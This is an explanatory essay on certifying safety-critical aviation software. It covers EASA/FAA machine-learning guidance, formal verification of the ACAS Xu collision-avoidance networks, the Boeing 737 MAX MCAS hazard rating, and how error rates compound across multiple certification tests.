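The argument against exclusions is that they can keep out designs that would save lives. EASA itself told the 2026 conference that some AI applications allow safety improvements that conventional methods can't achieve. A speaker quoted in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* argued that authorities should judge a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether or not it uses a neural network. This argument is persuasive where people can test the behaviour adequately, which they can't do at level A.

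An emergency landing system tests both arguments. The Swiss company Daedalean once planned a level B system that would land an aircraft automatically in an emergency, and Issue 02 would exclude it. Suppose that in 10 million flights a year by pilots flying alone, 10 pilots lose consciousness and 9 of their aircraft crash. With the system, only 2 crash. The system saves 7 aircraft a year, so it makes flying safer if it causes fewer than 7 crashes a year on the other flights, or about one per 1.4 million flights. Showing that by testing alone would take about 4.3 million flights without such a crash. The exclusion looks reasonable, because even a comparison with today's accidents needs evidence that the company can't realistically collect.

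But suppose the network has no access to the controls until a passenger presses a guarded button. It can then hardly cause a crash on an ordinary flight, and a few hundred trial landings would show whether it usually lands safely. This version would very probably save lives, and the company could prove it. An exclusion based on assurance level could still shut it out, because a wrong command near the ground could destroy the aircraft. (Conventional systems can already land some light aircraft in this emergency, which weakens the argument wherever they are available.)

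Authorities could keep the general limit and still allow for such cases by asking what happens if the aircraft flies without the system. They would then consider a system above level C if flying without it is much worse and something simple outside the network limits the harm the network can do. EASA already has a tool for individual projects, the special condition, which it uses where the general rules don't fit a design. It issued one for machine learning, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022). According to its AI roadmap, though, EASA has so far used special conditions to apply its concept papers to certification projects, so the papers' limits still apply.

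### Where the rules stood in autumn 2026

None of the European texts was final by September 2026. The comment period for the 2025 proposal had closed in March, and AVweb reported during EASA's conference in Cologne that the comments were still unanswered. EASA had not yet published a second proposal, planned for 2026, that would apply the general conditions to particular areas of aviation. The comment period for Issue 03 had closed on 12 August.

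The joint standard has also taken a long time. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. The committee then planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June, but warned that the schedule could change. It is unclear whether the committee kept to this schedule. A second issue of the standard is meant to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning.

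The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for AI Safety Assurance* separates "learned" AI, which is fixed before approval, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. EASA makes a similar distinction for online learning. Since then, the FAA has preferred to proceed one use at a time. Another speaker quoted by Autonomy Global said the agency wants companies to "help teach the regulator" through concrete projects. A technical report from June 2026, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

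### The first product in the queue

Daedalean's PilotEye, the furthest along of the publicly known applications, uses a camera and a neural network to spot other aircraft and warn the pilot. AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (2025) reports that the company is seeking level C approval from both the FAA and EASA for PilotEye and a helicopter version called Ailumina Vista. Both products therefore fall under the new guidance.

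Daedalean applied for approval of PilotEye in December 2021 and expected to receive it in 2023. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* later gave the expected date as early 2025. In October 2025 the pilots' association AOPA reported that no authority had yet certified any safety-critical AI for civil aviation. Neither the FAA nor EASA appears to have announced a decision on PilotEye since.

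Daedalean also helped to write the conditions it now has to meet. It proposed a concept of learning assurance in 2020, and EASA used it in its first guidance. The agency could hardly have written workable conditions without engineers who had built such a system. But a company will naturally suggest conditions its own product can satisfy, so EASA needs outsiders to ask what those conditions might miss.

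Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, told AOPA that nobody had begun to test the new concepts in practice before this project. The authorities have therefore had to work out their method while applying it, so the delay doesn't show that the detector works badly. A second company should get a decision sooner on a similar detector, even one that works no better.

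## Mathematical checks of a neural collision-avoidance system

EASA's conditions mostly concern how a maker collects data and trains a network. If the network is small, engineers can also check it mathematically after training. A program can search a range of inputs for one that produces a wrong answer, or prove that none exists. One of the most popular test cases is a set of experimental networks for ACAS Xu, a system under development that tells unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision.

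### From a table to 45 networks

The developers of ACAS Xu first stored its advice in a large table. According to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), the table needed more than 2 GB of memory, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce it in less than 3 MB. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes FAA-sponsored work on this. The networks also cover situations between the table's entries, and sometimes do better than the table.

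The system uses seven facts about its own aircraft and the other one, called the intruder.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | Distance to the intruder | 0 to 60,760 feet |
| θ | Direction of the intruder, measured from the aircraft's own heading | −π to π radians |
| ψ | Intruder's heading, measured from the aircraft's own heading | −π to π radians |
| v_own | Aircraft's own speed | 100 to 1,200 feet per second |
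| v_int | Intruder's speed | 0 to 1,200 feet per second |
| τ | Time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation | Nine values, 0 to 100 seconds |
| a_prev | Previous advisory | Five possible advisories |

The system uses 45 networks, one for each combination of τ and previous advisory. Each network takes the other five facts as inputs, has 300 neurons in six layers, and produces a score for each of five possible advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak turn to the left or right (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong turn to the left or right (3 degrees per second). The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

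Developers had earlier tested the collision-avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues point out that these tests can't rule out a bad answer for some input between the ones tested.

### Two of the properties

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties that the networks should have. Property 3 covers an intruder that is close, straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. In that case the network must not give "clear of conflict" the lowest score:

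1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960 ⇒ score(clear) > lowest of the other four scores

Property 8 covers an intruder behind and to the right, flying in nearly the same direction. The previous advisory was "weak left", and the aircraft won't lose their vertical separation for 100 seconds. The network should either continue the weak left turn or give the all-clear:

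0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760, −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π, −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1, and both speeds from 600 to 1,200 ⇒ the lowest score is score(clear) or score(weak left)

Both have the form of Burton's ideal requirement, a guarantee for every input that satisfies certain assumptions. A proof is possible here because five numbers describe each input completely, whereas nobody can prove such a requirement for every pedestrian on every road.

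### Searching for an input that breaks a property

Katz and colleagues wrote a program called Reluplex to check these properties. It looks for a counterexample, which is an input that satisfies the conditions on the left of the arrow and violates the one on the right. If Reluplex establishes that no counterexample exists, it has proved the property.

Each neuron is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes on a positive sum and otherwise gives zero. Once every neuron is fixed as on or off, the network only adds and multiplies by constants, and a standard method called simplex can check whether any input meets all the conditions. But 300 neurons have 2^300 on-off combinations, or about 2 × 10^90, so no program can try them all.

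A network with two neurons is small enough to check by hand. Katz and colleagues use this one as an illustration:

h1 = max(0, x), h2 = max(0, −x), y = h1 + h2

Suppose that x can be anything from −1 to 1, and that y must always stay below 1.5. A counterexample would be an x for which y is 1.5 or more. Each neuron's output can reach 1, so a quick estimate allows y to be as high as 2, which settles nothing. Splitting the first neuron into its two cases gives the answer:

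- If the first neuron is on, x is at least 0. Then −x is 0 or less, so h2 = 0 and y = x, which is at most 1.
- If it is off, x is 0 or less. Then h1 = 0 and h2 = −x, so y = −x, which is also at most 1.

Neither case contains a counterexample, so y stays below 1.5 for every x in the range, including values no tester would try. If y instead had to stay below 0.8, every x from 0.8 to 1 in the first case would be a counterexample. Anyone could confirm this for x = 0.9, for example, by putting it into the network.

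One split was enough for both neurons, because fixing the first also fixed the second. Similarly, Katz and colleagues often found in large networks that after Reluplex had split about 10% of the neurons, the limits on the remaining ones determined whether each was on or off.

Reluplex also delays splitting neurons. It starts with a guess that may break the rules and repairs it step by step. For the small network, Katz and colleagues ask whether some x from 0 to 1 gives a y from 0.5 to 1. Reluplex starts with every value at zero. It raises y to 0.5, so h1 must also be 0.5. The sum going into that neuron is still 0, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5, which requires x = 0.5. The second neuron then receives −0.5 and correctly outputs 0. All the values now satisfy the rules, so Reluplex has found an answer without splitting any neuron. If it has to repair the same neuron five times, it splits that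 neuron.

### Results for the ten properties

| Property | Networks checked | Proved | Broken | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| 3. Close intruder, head-on: not "clear" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Close intruder ahead, flying away more slowly: not "clear" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
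| 5, 6, 9 and 10. A particular advisory in each of four situations | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 171 | 130 | 36 | 5 |

The five undecided checks ran out of time. Some of the successful ones were also slow, and checking property 6 on a single network took 50 hours.

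A proof can be less reassuring than it sounds. In property 3, two aircraft at most 1,800 feet apart approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. Even an immediate strong turn would move an aircraft only about 22 feet sideways in that time, so if the two are at the same altitude, the network's correct answer comes far too late to keep them apart. The property also covers only about one 40-millionth of each network's input range. Property 7 covers the whole range of one network, but it rules out only one kind of mistake.

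### When a counterexample is a clear negative

Measurement error is hardly a concern with a counterexample, because anyone can run the network on that input and check the output. Far fewer assumptions could be wrong than in the keypad trial. But a counterexample justifies refusing the network only if the property is required and the input can occur in flight.

Property 2 wasn't truly required. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, and the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so an aircraft that is already turning may get advice to keep turning even if the intruder is more than ten miles away. The researchers' judgement seems right, because an unnecessary turn with no other aircraft nearby is a nuisance but not much of a danger. An authority that had treated property 2 as a necessary condition would have rejected nearly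 all the networks. Still, an authority should decide which properties are required before it sees the results, as it should with an accuracy floor.

Property 8 is a better candidate. The network's output differed from the table it was supposed to reproduce, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. The same discrepancy had appeared in simulations, which suggests that it could occur in flight.

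Some counterexamples are harmless because they could not occur in operation. Reluplex treats any combination of values in the permitted range as possible, but in operation the previous advisory depends on the situation. Suppose a network for aircraft already in a strong left turn gives a bad answer when the intruder is in a certain position. If the system would never have advised a strong left turn one second before the intruder got there, the bad answer does no harm.

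### From one wrong advisory to a collision

The system issues a new advisory every second. The aircraft in property 8 has 100 seconds before it loses vertical separation, so later advisories could correct a single wrong one. But a series of advisories can break none of the ten properties and still end in a collision. To find out whether the advisories lead to a collision, engineers have to analyse the networks together with the movements of both aircraft.

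Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, did this for all 45 networks. They looked for near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and come within 500 feet horizontally. Each encounter had to start with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, beyond the system's range.

The checks used assumptions that made collisions easier to avoid than in real flight. The sensors were perfect, and the aircraft using the system followed every advisory exactly and at once. Both aircraft kept a constant speed, and the intruder flew in a straight line. A collision under these assumptions therefore can't be blamed on a noisy sensor or a slow response. The same assumptions would weaken a proof of safety, because real intruders can turn.

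Bak and Tran worked backwards from the collisions:

1. They divided all possible near collisions into about 1.27 million groups, according to the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings and the last advisory.
2. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. They rounded those earlier situations to a grid and ran the networks on each grid point, keeping only the situations in which the networks would have issued the advisory that led to the collision.
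4. They repeated this second by second until no earlier situation was left, or until the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, which meant that a complete path to a collision existed.
5. They replayed each such path with the original networks, without rounding. If the aircraft didn't collide, they made the grid finer and tried again.

The search usually found a real counterexample in less than a minute. In one, the aircraft was slow and the intruder came from beyond the system's range. The system advised a turn as soon as the intruder was in range, but the two aircraft still collided. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this.

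Bak and Tran were more concerned about a case in which the intruder approached from behind and the system turned the aircraft back into the intruder's path when it was already moving away. In a third case, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. The intruder's direction had just passed from −π to π, which are the same direction (straight behind) but opposite ends of the network's input range. They think this jump probably caused the collision. A property that covers only a single advisory can't describe this kind of fault, because the fault involves a change from one second to the next.

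### Would these collisions justify a refusal?

No system could prevent every collision, so preventing them all can't be a necessary condition. Bak and Tran acknowledge that a faster intruder can defeat any advice by manoeuvring to cause a collision. Developers therefore usually simulate many encounters and compare the number of near collisions with and without the system. By that measure, a system that prevents 100 collisions and causes one is a great improvement.

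A narrower condition is much closer to necessary. With perfect information, the system must not steer an aircraft from a safe path into an intruder that is flying straight. The prototype failed this condition when the intruder came from behind, and the replay with the original networks confirmed the failure. The same encounter would end the same way every time. This is a clear reason not to approve these networks over their whole operating range, even if they would reduce collisions on average, because the developers could retrain them or go back to using the lookup table. It is not a reason to reject ACAS Xu itself or a corrected network.

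Testing alone might not have found the fault. Bak and Tran also ran random simulations in batches of 1.5 million encounters. When both aircraft were at the same altitude, each batch contained about 17 near collisions on average. When the aircraft gradually lost their vertical separation, the average was only 0.07, so about 14 batches out of 15 would have contained none. In the few near collisions that these latter simulations found, the aircraft never flew faster than 343 feet per second, whereas the backward search found one at 964 feet per second.

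Another response is to restrict the claim. Bak and Tran proved that a version of the system that rounds its inputs is safe if the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. But those speeds are about 680 to 820 miles per hour, so the result is of little use for most drones. It also doesn't apply to the original networks, which don't round their inputs. And the analysis checked for near collisions only once a second, so it could miss one between checks. In that time, two fast aircraft flying head-on can travel more than 2,000 feet combined and pass through the danger zone. However, a search over so many starting positions would probably find a similar near collision.

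### Proofs and computer arithmetic

Proofs about neural networks usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. In the 32-bit arithmetic that many networks use, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. If two scores are almost equal, a much smaller error could change which advisory the system issues.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding error can make a proof wrong in practice. A checking program had classified a trained network as robust, meaning that small changes to an input wouldn't change the answer, but they found inputs for which this was false. They also designed networks to make another checking program give wrong results. Reluplex rounds its numbers too. Katz and colleagues had it measure the accumulated error regularly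 and correct its equations if the error grew too large, but they acknowledged that this doesn't guarantee a correct result.

Rounding can also cast doubt on a counterexample. An annual competition for programs that check neural networks used to accept counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a small margin, so in principle one program could prove a property, another could break it, and both would count as right. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter rule. The input must now satisfy its conditions exactly, and the organisers run the network on it themselves with one fixed version of the software. If the output misses its condition by no more than 0.0001, the program still gets its points, but the result can't be used to penalise a program that claimed a proof. The organisers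 concede that the answer in such borderline cases may depend on the software that runs the network. An authority could avoid this problem by running each counterexample on the computer that the aircraft will use.

A proof is much harder to check, because an authority can't run the network on every input. The program that came fourth in 2026 returned 2,637 valid results and 94 that were incorrect or lacked a counterexample. The winner had one such faulty result. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that someone else can check.

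If the maker builds the rounding used by Bak and Tran into the product, the network can receive only a limited number of different inputs, and engineers can run it on each of them. This works for a network of any size or type, usually with a small loss of performance, but only if the network has few input variables. It doesn't work for images, which have far too many pixels.

### How large a network can programs check?

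Verification programs have improved since 2017. In the 2026 competition, three of them settled all 186 ACAS Xu checks with a limit of 116 seconds per check, including the five that Reluplex left undecided. A timeout in 2017 was therefore no evidence against the networks.

They proved 139 of the properties and disproved 47, but the 47 may not all be faults. If Reluplex's results were right, 35 of them are the violations of property 2 that the researchers had judged acceptable. The competition also checks properties 3 and 4 on three networks that Katz and colleagues had left out. Those networks handle aircraft that won't lose vertical separation for at least a minute, so "clear of conflict" may well be the right answer.

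| Networks | Checks | Settled by the best program |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 100% |
| Wear of aircraft parts | 62 | 100% |
| Image classifiers with 19 or 21 layers | 200 | 80% |
| Image classifiers trained to make proofs easier | 60 | 63% |

Collins Aerospace supplied the networks in the second row, which predict how much longer an aircraft part will last. Seven programs settled all 62 checks, so programs can already check small networks of practical interest to aviation.

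The percentages for images are lower partly because the researchers who proposed these checks chose difficult cases. The team behind the winning program proposed those in the third row and left out the easiest ones. A researcher at RWTH Aachen University proposed those in the fourth row, and the winning program had already run out of time on nearly a third of them after 1,000 seconds. Before that selection, it had run out of time on only 5% of 60,000 checks. Ladner and colleagues nevertheless call this a major bottleneck. The number of parameters doesn't reliably predict difficulty either. One network in the competition has 138 million parameters, compared with about 13,000 in each ACAS Xu network, but some of its checks change only a single pixel.

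For image networks, deciding what to prove is the harder problem. In ACAS Xu, "close and straight ahead" is a simple condition on two numbers, but nobody can write a similar formula that picks out exactly the images that contain an aircraft. Most image checks therefore determine whether small changes in the brightness of one particular image could alter the network's answer. The maker of a camera system like PilotEye could prove that such changes have no effect on the answer for thousands of images and still not know whether the network would detect an aircraft in a new one.

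Training a network to resist such changes can also make it less accurate. The competition's classifiers for small photographs of ten kinds of object identified about 84% of them correctly when trained to withstand very small changes, but only about 57% when trained to withstand changes four times as large. An authority that required only proof of resistance to the larger changes could approve a network that misidentifies about four photographs in ten.

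## The Boeing 737 MAX and a safety condition that was not triggered

The flight-control software involved in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes was conventional code, not machine learning, but it shows how an approval process can miss a design it was meant to reject. US certification practice already required that no single failure cause a catastrophe. One faulty sensor could make the software push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly, but Boeing had rated that failure as less than catastrophic, so the condition never applied.

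Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX in the United States three days later.

### A condition that depends on a rating

The regulation then in force, 14 CFR 25.1309, required any failure that "would prevent the continued safe flight and landing of the airplane" to be extremely improbable. In practice, the usual limit was one per billion flight hours. The FAA's 1988 guidance on meeting the regulation also ruled out any single failure with that effect. Designers had to assume that any one part could fail on any flight, however reliable it was, and make sure the aircraft would survive.

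The condition that a system must not rely on one sensor if a wrong reading would be catastrophic is sound. No test could confirm that a single sensor meets the one-in-a-billion limit, but if two sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are unrelated, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. A reviewer can also check the condition from a diagram, and a design that violates it clearly fails.

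However, the condition has the form

the effect is catastrophic ⇒ no single failure can cause it

A design automatically satisfies this condition if its maker gives the effect any milder rating. The condition did not apply to the 737 MAX software because of a judgement made during its approval, whereas the law leaves general chatbots out of the FDA's conditions.

### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) gives the system's purpose as keeping the handling consistent with earlier 737s. A team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities wrote in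 the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the aircraft might not have met the FAA's handling requirements without MCAS. Boeing therefore added MCAS partly to satisfy one necessary condition, but the resulting design should have failed another.

The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time. MCAS could act when the pilots were flying manually with the flaps retracted. Pilots could stop or reverse it with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS started again five seconds later. To keep it from restarting, they had to disconnect the stabilizer's motor with two cutout switches.

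Boeing originally designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed. During flight tests, it extended the system to low speeds because the aircraft behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall. The stabilizer has less effect at low speed, so it has to move further. The aviation website AirlineRatings, reporting on the Indonesian investigation, gives the full movement MCAS could command as 2.5 degrees.

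MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so a full movement of 2.5 degrees took about nine seconds. The pilots' switches moved it at only 0.2 degrees per second, so undoing a full movement took over 12 seconds. A pilot who pressed the switch for three seconds each time would recover 0.6 degrees, leaving the stabilizer 1.9 degrees further nose-down after every cycle.

### How Boeing rated the failure

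Aircraft makers rate each failure by its worst effect. The rating sets the software's design assurance level and the highest acceptable probability of that failure. Boeing rated several MCAS failures separately.

| Rating | Usual ceiling, per flight hour | MCAS failure that Boeing put here |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | MCAS stops working |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | MCAS moves the stabilizer wrongly in normal flight |
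| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | MCAS moves it wrongly in rarer flight conditions |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion, and no single failure | None |

A "major" failure makes the aircraft harder to control or gives the crew more work, but they can cope. The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed the basis for this rating in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing assumed that pilots would readily notice the moving trim wheel, the dropping nose or the heavier control column. It also assumed that they would then correct the aircraft without exceptional skill or strength, and follow the procedure for a runaway stabilizer if the movement continued.

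Boeing allowed pilots four seconds, one to recognise the problem and three to react. In that time the stabilizer would move just over one degree, less than half of the 2.5 degrees available, and Boeing expected pilots to overcome this easily.

The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting the figure. It traced the three-second reaction time to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found much longer reaction times, even for events the pilots expected.

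Boeing tested the pilots' response in a simulator by moving the stabilizer directly, without simulating a faulty sensor. A false sensor reading also set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The accident crews therefore had to recognise several problems at once, while the pilots in the test had only one. Boeing told the NTSB that it had focused on the response to unintended MCAS operation, whatever the cause.

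The sources differ on what happened after Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. According to the NTSB, pilots evaluated the hazards again in a simulator after March 2016, and Boeing kept the same hazard rating. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of any software version later than the one with only high-speed values. Both accounts could be true if the simulator results never reached the formal safety assessment. AirlineRatings reports that Boeing didn't test the full 2.5 degrees in a simulator or examine repeated activations. Boeing had reasoned that several activations were no worse than one, because the crew would fully correct each before the next.

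### What a higher rating would have required

If Boeing had rated the failure in normal flight as hazardous, Boeing would normally have had to do two more rigorous analyses. One traces the effects of each part failing, and the other traces the dangerous outcome back to every combination of failures that could cause it. Either should have drawn attention to the single sensor. A catastrophic rating would have triggered the single-failure condition, which the design would have failed.

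Boeing rated an MCAS malfunction as hazardous in rarer flight conditions, but it assumed that the aircraft would be in those conditions only a thousandth of the time. This assumption loosened the limit on MCAS malfunctions from one in 10 million hours to one in 10,000. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the FAA had meant the one-in-a-thousand factor for choosing test flights, not for calculating the risk of a failure.

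In a separate analysis, Boeing examined combined failures across the aircraft. For the angle-of-attack sensors, it covered only the worst case, in which one sensor had stopped working and the other gave wrong readings. Boeing already considered that case catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis after adding MCAS. As a result, nobody examined what could now happen if just one sensor gave wrong readings.

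### How reliable would pilots have to be?

The ceilings in the table imply a standard for the pilots. Suppose MCAS malfunctions as often as a major rating allows, once in 100,000 hours, and a share p of crews fail to recover. The aircraft is then lost at a rate of

p × 1/100,000 per flight hour

To keep this below one in a billion, p must be below 1 in 10,000. Showing that p is this low with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 surprised crews, all of whom recovered, by the same calculation that applied to hours of failure-free testing. No simulator programme could test nearly that many. The single-failure condition is useful because it doesn't depend on knowing p.

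Investigators described three crews who faced the fault, and two of them lost their aircraft. These crews weren't a random sample, since investigators studied the surviving crew's flight only because the same aircraft crashed on its next flight. If they had been, the 95% interval for p would run from 9% to 99%. But even if p were only 1%, it would be a hundred times too high.

The surviving crew are the best evidence for Boeing's rating, because they show that pilots could recover. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, describes their flight. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit warned them that the aircraft was diving. The captain used the cutout switches only after at least three automatic movements, and more than two minutes after he had radioed an urgent problem. When he later turned the motor back on, the fault returned almost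 immediately, and he switched the motor off again. The crew landed safely, but they did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

By the time of the Ethiopian flight, the FAA had ordered new instructions for this fault, which were to turn off the stabilizer motor with the cutout switches and leave it off. Flight recorder data suggest that the crew did use the switches, but the aircraft was already badly out of balance. With the motor off, pilots have to turn the stabilizer by hand, which becomes harder as speed increases. About half a minute before the crash, the motor was apparently on again, and another automatic movement followed. So the right procedure was not always enough once the stabilizer had moved too far.

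### Why nobody corrected the rating

The FAA lets approved manufacturers carry out parts of certification on its behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 people doing this work, while the FAA office that oversaw them had 45, including 24 engineers. The FAA first kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own review and later delegated them to Boeing. Delegation is common among aviation authorities, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review didn't consider its extent unsafe in itself, provided the FAA oversaw it adequately. But the panel believed that more FAA involvement in this case would probably have led to a safer design.

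The FAA would have struggled to judge the rating from the documents it had. Boeing spread its description of MCAS across several of them, and none made clear to the FAA's engineers which sensor signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabilizer. Some still described the system before the low-speed extension. In early 2016 MCAS also disappeared from the draft pilots' manual, so the FAA's training specialists didn't fully know about it.

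The rules for updating an older aircraft also contributed, because they focused the review on each change and whatever it affected. The angle-of-attack sensors fell outside the review because they were the same as on the previous 737 and MCAS didn't affect them, even though they affected MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that future reviews also cover the parts of an aircraft that affect a new or changed system.

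### Was the design compliant?

The investigations assigned blame differently. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, blames design flaws, faulty assumptions, and management failures at both Boeing and the FAA, and accuses the FAA of being too close to Boeing. According to The Phnom Penh Post, the Indonesian investigators found the design and certification inadequate, but also found that Lion Air's maintenance crews had missed a miscalibrated sensor. DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that they also cited poor pilot training. The NTSB's chairman stressed that its recommendations dealt with the certification assumptions and didn't analyse the pilots' actions.

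The House report notes that Boeing and the FAA suggested the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee's staff replied that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the regulations must be flawed.

Boeing could reasonably defend its assumptions about pilots, which the NTSB found consistent with FAA rules and guidance. Its omission of some alerts is harder to defend. The same regulation required manufacturers to consider the warnings a crew would receive and the action the crew would have to take, but Boeing's assessment left out the alerts that a false sensor reading would cause. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also questioned the aircraft's compliance with several other rules. The regulations gave too little guidance on pilots' responses, but reading them more strictly could still have exposed the error.

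### Would the reforms catch the next misclassification?

The FAA (2021) listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor as the first safety issue the redesign had to resolve, and repeated MCAS commands as the second. The new software compares both sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree too much. MCAS now acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it can't move the stabilizer so far that pilots are unable to hold the nose up with the control column. These changes address the known fault without relying on pilots to react within four seconds. The FAA let the aircraft return to service in November 2020.

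A month later, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Makers must now tell the FAA about systems that can operate critical controls without a pilot's command. For critical design features, the FAA must check the maker's assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates certification work. This check is the reform most likely to catch a wrong rating, because it happens before anyone decides which conditions the design must meet. It requires FAA staff who can judge those assumptions, and in 2019 the agency had very few human-factors specialists in certification.

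In 2024 the FAA rewrote 14 CFR 25.1309 to state explicitly that a catastrophic failure condition must not result from a single failure. An advisory group had recommended revising the rule in 2001, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review had urged the FAA to hurry. The new wording is harder to dispute, but the condition still applies only to failures rated catastrophic. It would not have stopped the original MCAS if Boeing had submitted it under this rule with the same "major" rating.

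The Joint Authorities Technical Review proposed a more direct remedy, in which the FAA would re-examine every "major" hazard that depends mainly on pilots' actions to see whether it could be catastrophic. Assuming that pilots never respond would be too strict, because many ordinary failures would then count as catastrophic and the FAA would have to refuse good aircraft. Pilots regularly practise for an engine failure, for example, so a maker can show how they respond. Boeing had no comparable evidence of how pilots respond to a false sensor reading and all the alerts it sets off, so the rating was left undecided.

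The FAA could treat such an undecided rating as catastrophic until the maker produces that evidence. For MCAS, this would have been a small burden. Boeing could have used the second sensor already on the aircraft and switched MCAS off when the two disagreed, and it had rated the loss of MCAS as a minor failure.

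## How errors build up across many conditions and repeated attempts

One response to the 737 MAX crashes is to add conditions, or to apply the existing ones to more designs. Each extra condition can catch another bad design, but it also adds to the risk of rejecting a good one by mistake. Companies can also try again after a refusal, which gives bad designs more chances to pass. An authority may therefore know the error rate of each test but not of its final decisions.

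### Twenty tests instead of one

Suppose an authority runs 20 tests and refuses any design that fails at least one. If an acceptable design has an independent 2% chance of failing each test, its chance of passing all 20 is 0.98^20, or about 67%, so the authority wrongly refuses about 33% of acceptable designs. To keep that share at 2%, the authority would need tests that each wrongly fail only about one acceptable design in 1,000.

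The extra tests also make a refusal less informative. In the first section's example, only 2% of the designs that failed the single test were acceptable. If unacceptable designs pass each of the 20 tests 60% of the time, nearly all of them will fail at least one test, but so will a third of the acceptable designs. About 12% of the refused designs are then acceptable. Passing all 20 tests becomes very strong evidence that a design is acceptable, since only one unacceptable design in 27,000 would do so.

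These figures change if the errors are correlated. If the same few acceptable designs fail every test, the authority wrongly refuses only 2% of acceptable designs. At the other extreme, if no acceptable design fails more than one test, it wrongly refuses 40%.

In practice, some designs are probably harder to test than others. Suppose 10% of acceptable designs are of a new kind that the tests handle badly, so each has an 11% chance of failing any one test, while an ordinary design has a 1% chance. The average chance is still 2%. The authority now wrongly refuses 25% of acceptable designs instead of 33%, but that includes 90% of the new kind. Correlation between a design's test results reduces the total number of wrongful refusals but concentrates them on new kinds of design.

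Passing all 20 tests is also weaker evidence that a design is acceptable when the tests' errors are correlated. If one unacceptable design in 100 has a fault that none of the tests can detect, at least 1% of unacceptable designs will pass all 20, about 270 times as many as when the errors were unrelated.

To reduce false rejections, the authority can repeat a failed test and refuse the design only if it fails again. This is better than letting a design fail one of the 20 tests, because each condition is necessary. If the second result is independent of the first, repeating failed tests cuts false rejections from 33% to less than 1%. However, it also gives a bad design a second chance to pass. If a design that lacks a property has a 10% chance of passing the test for it, the repeat raises that chance to 19%.

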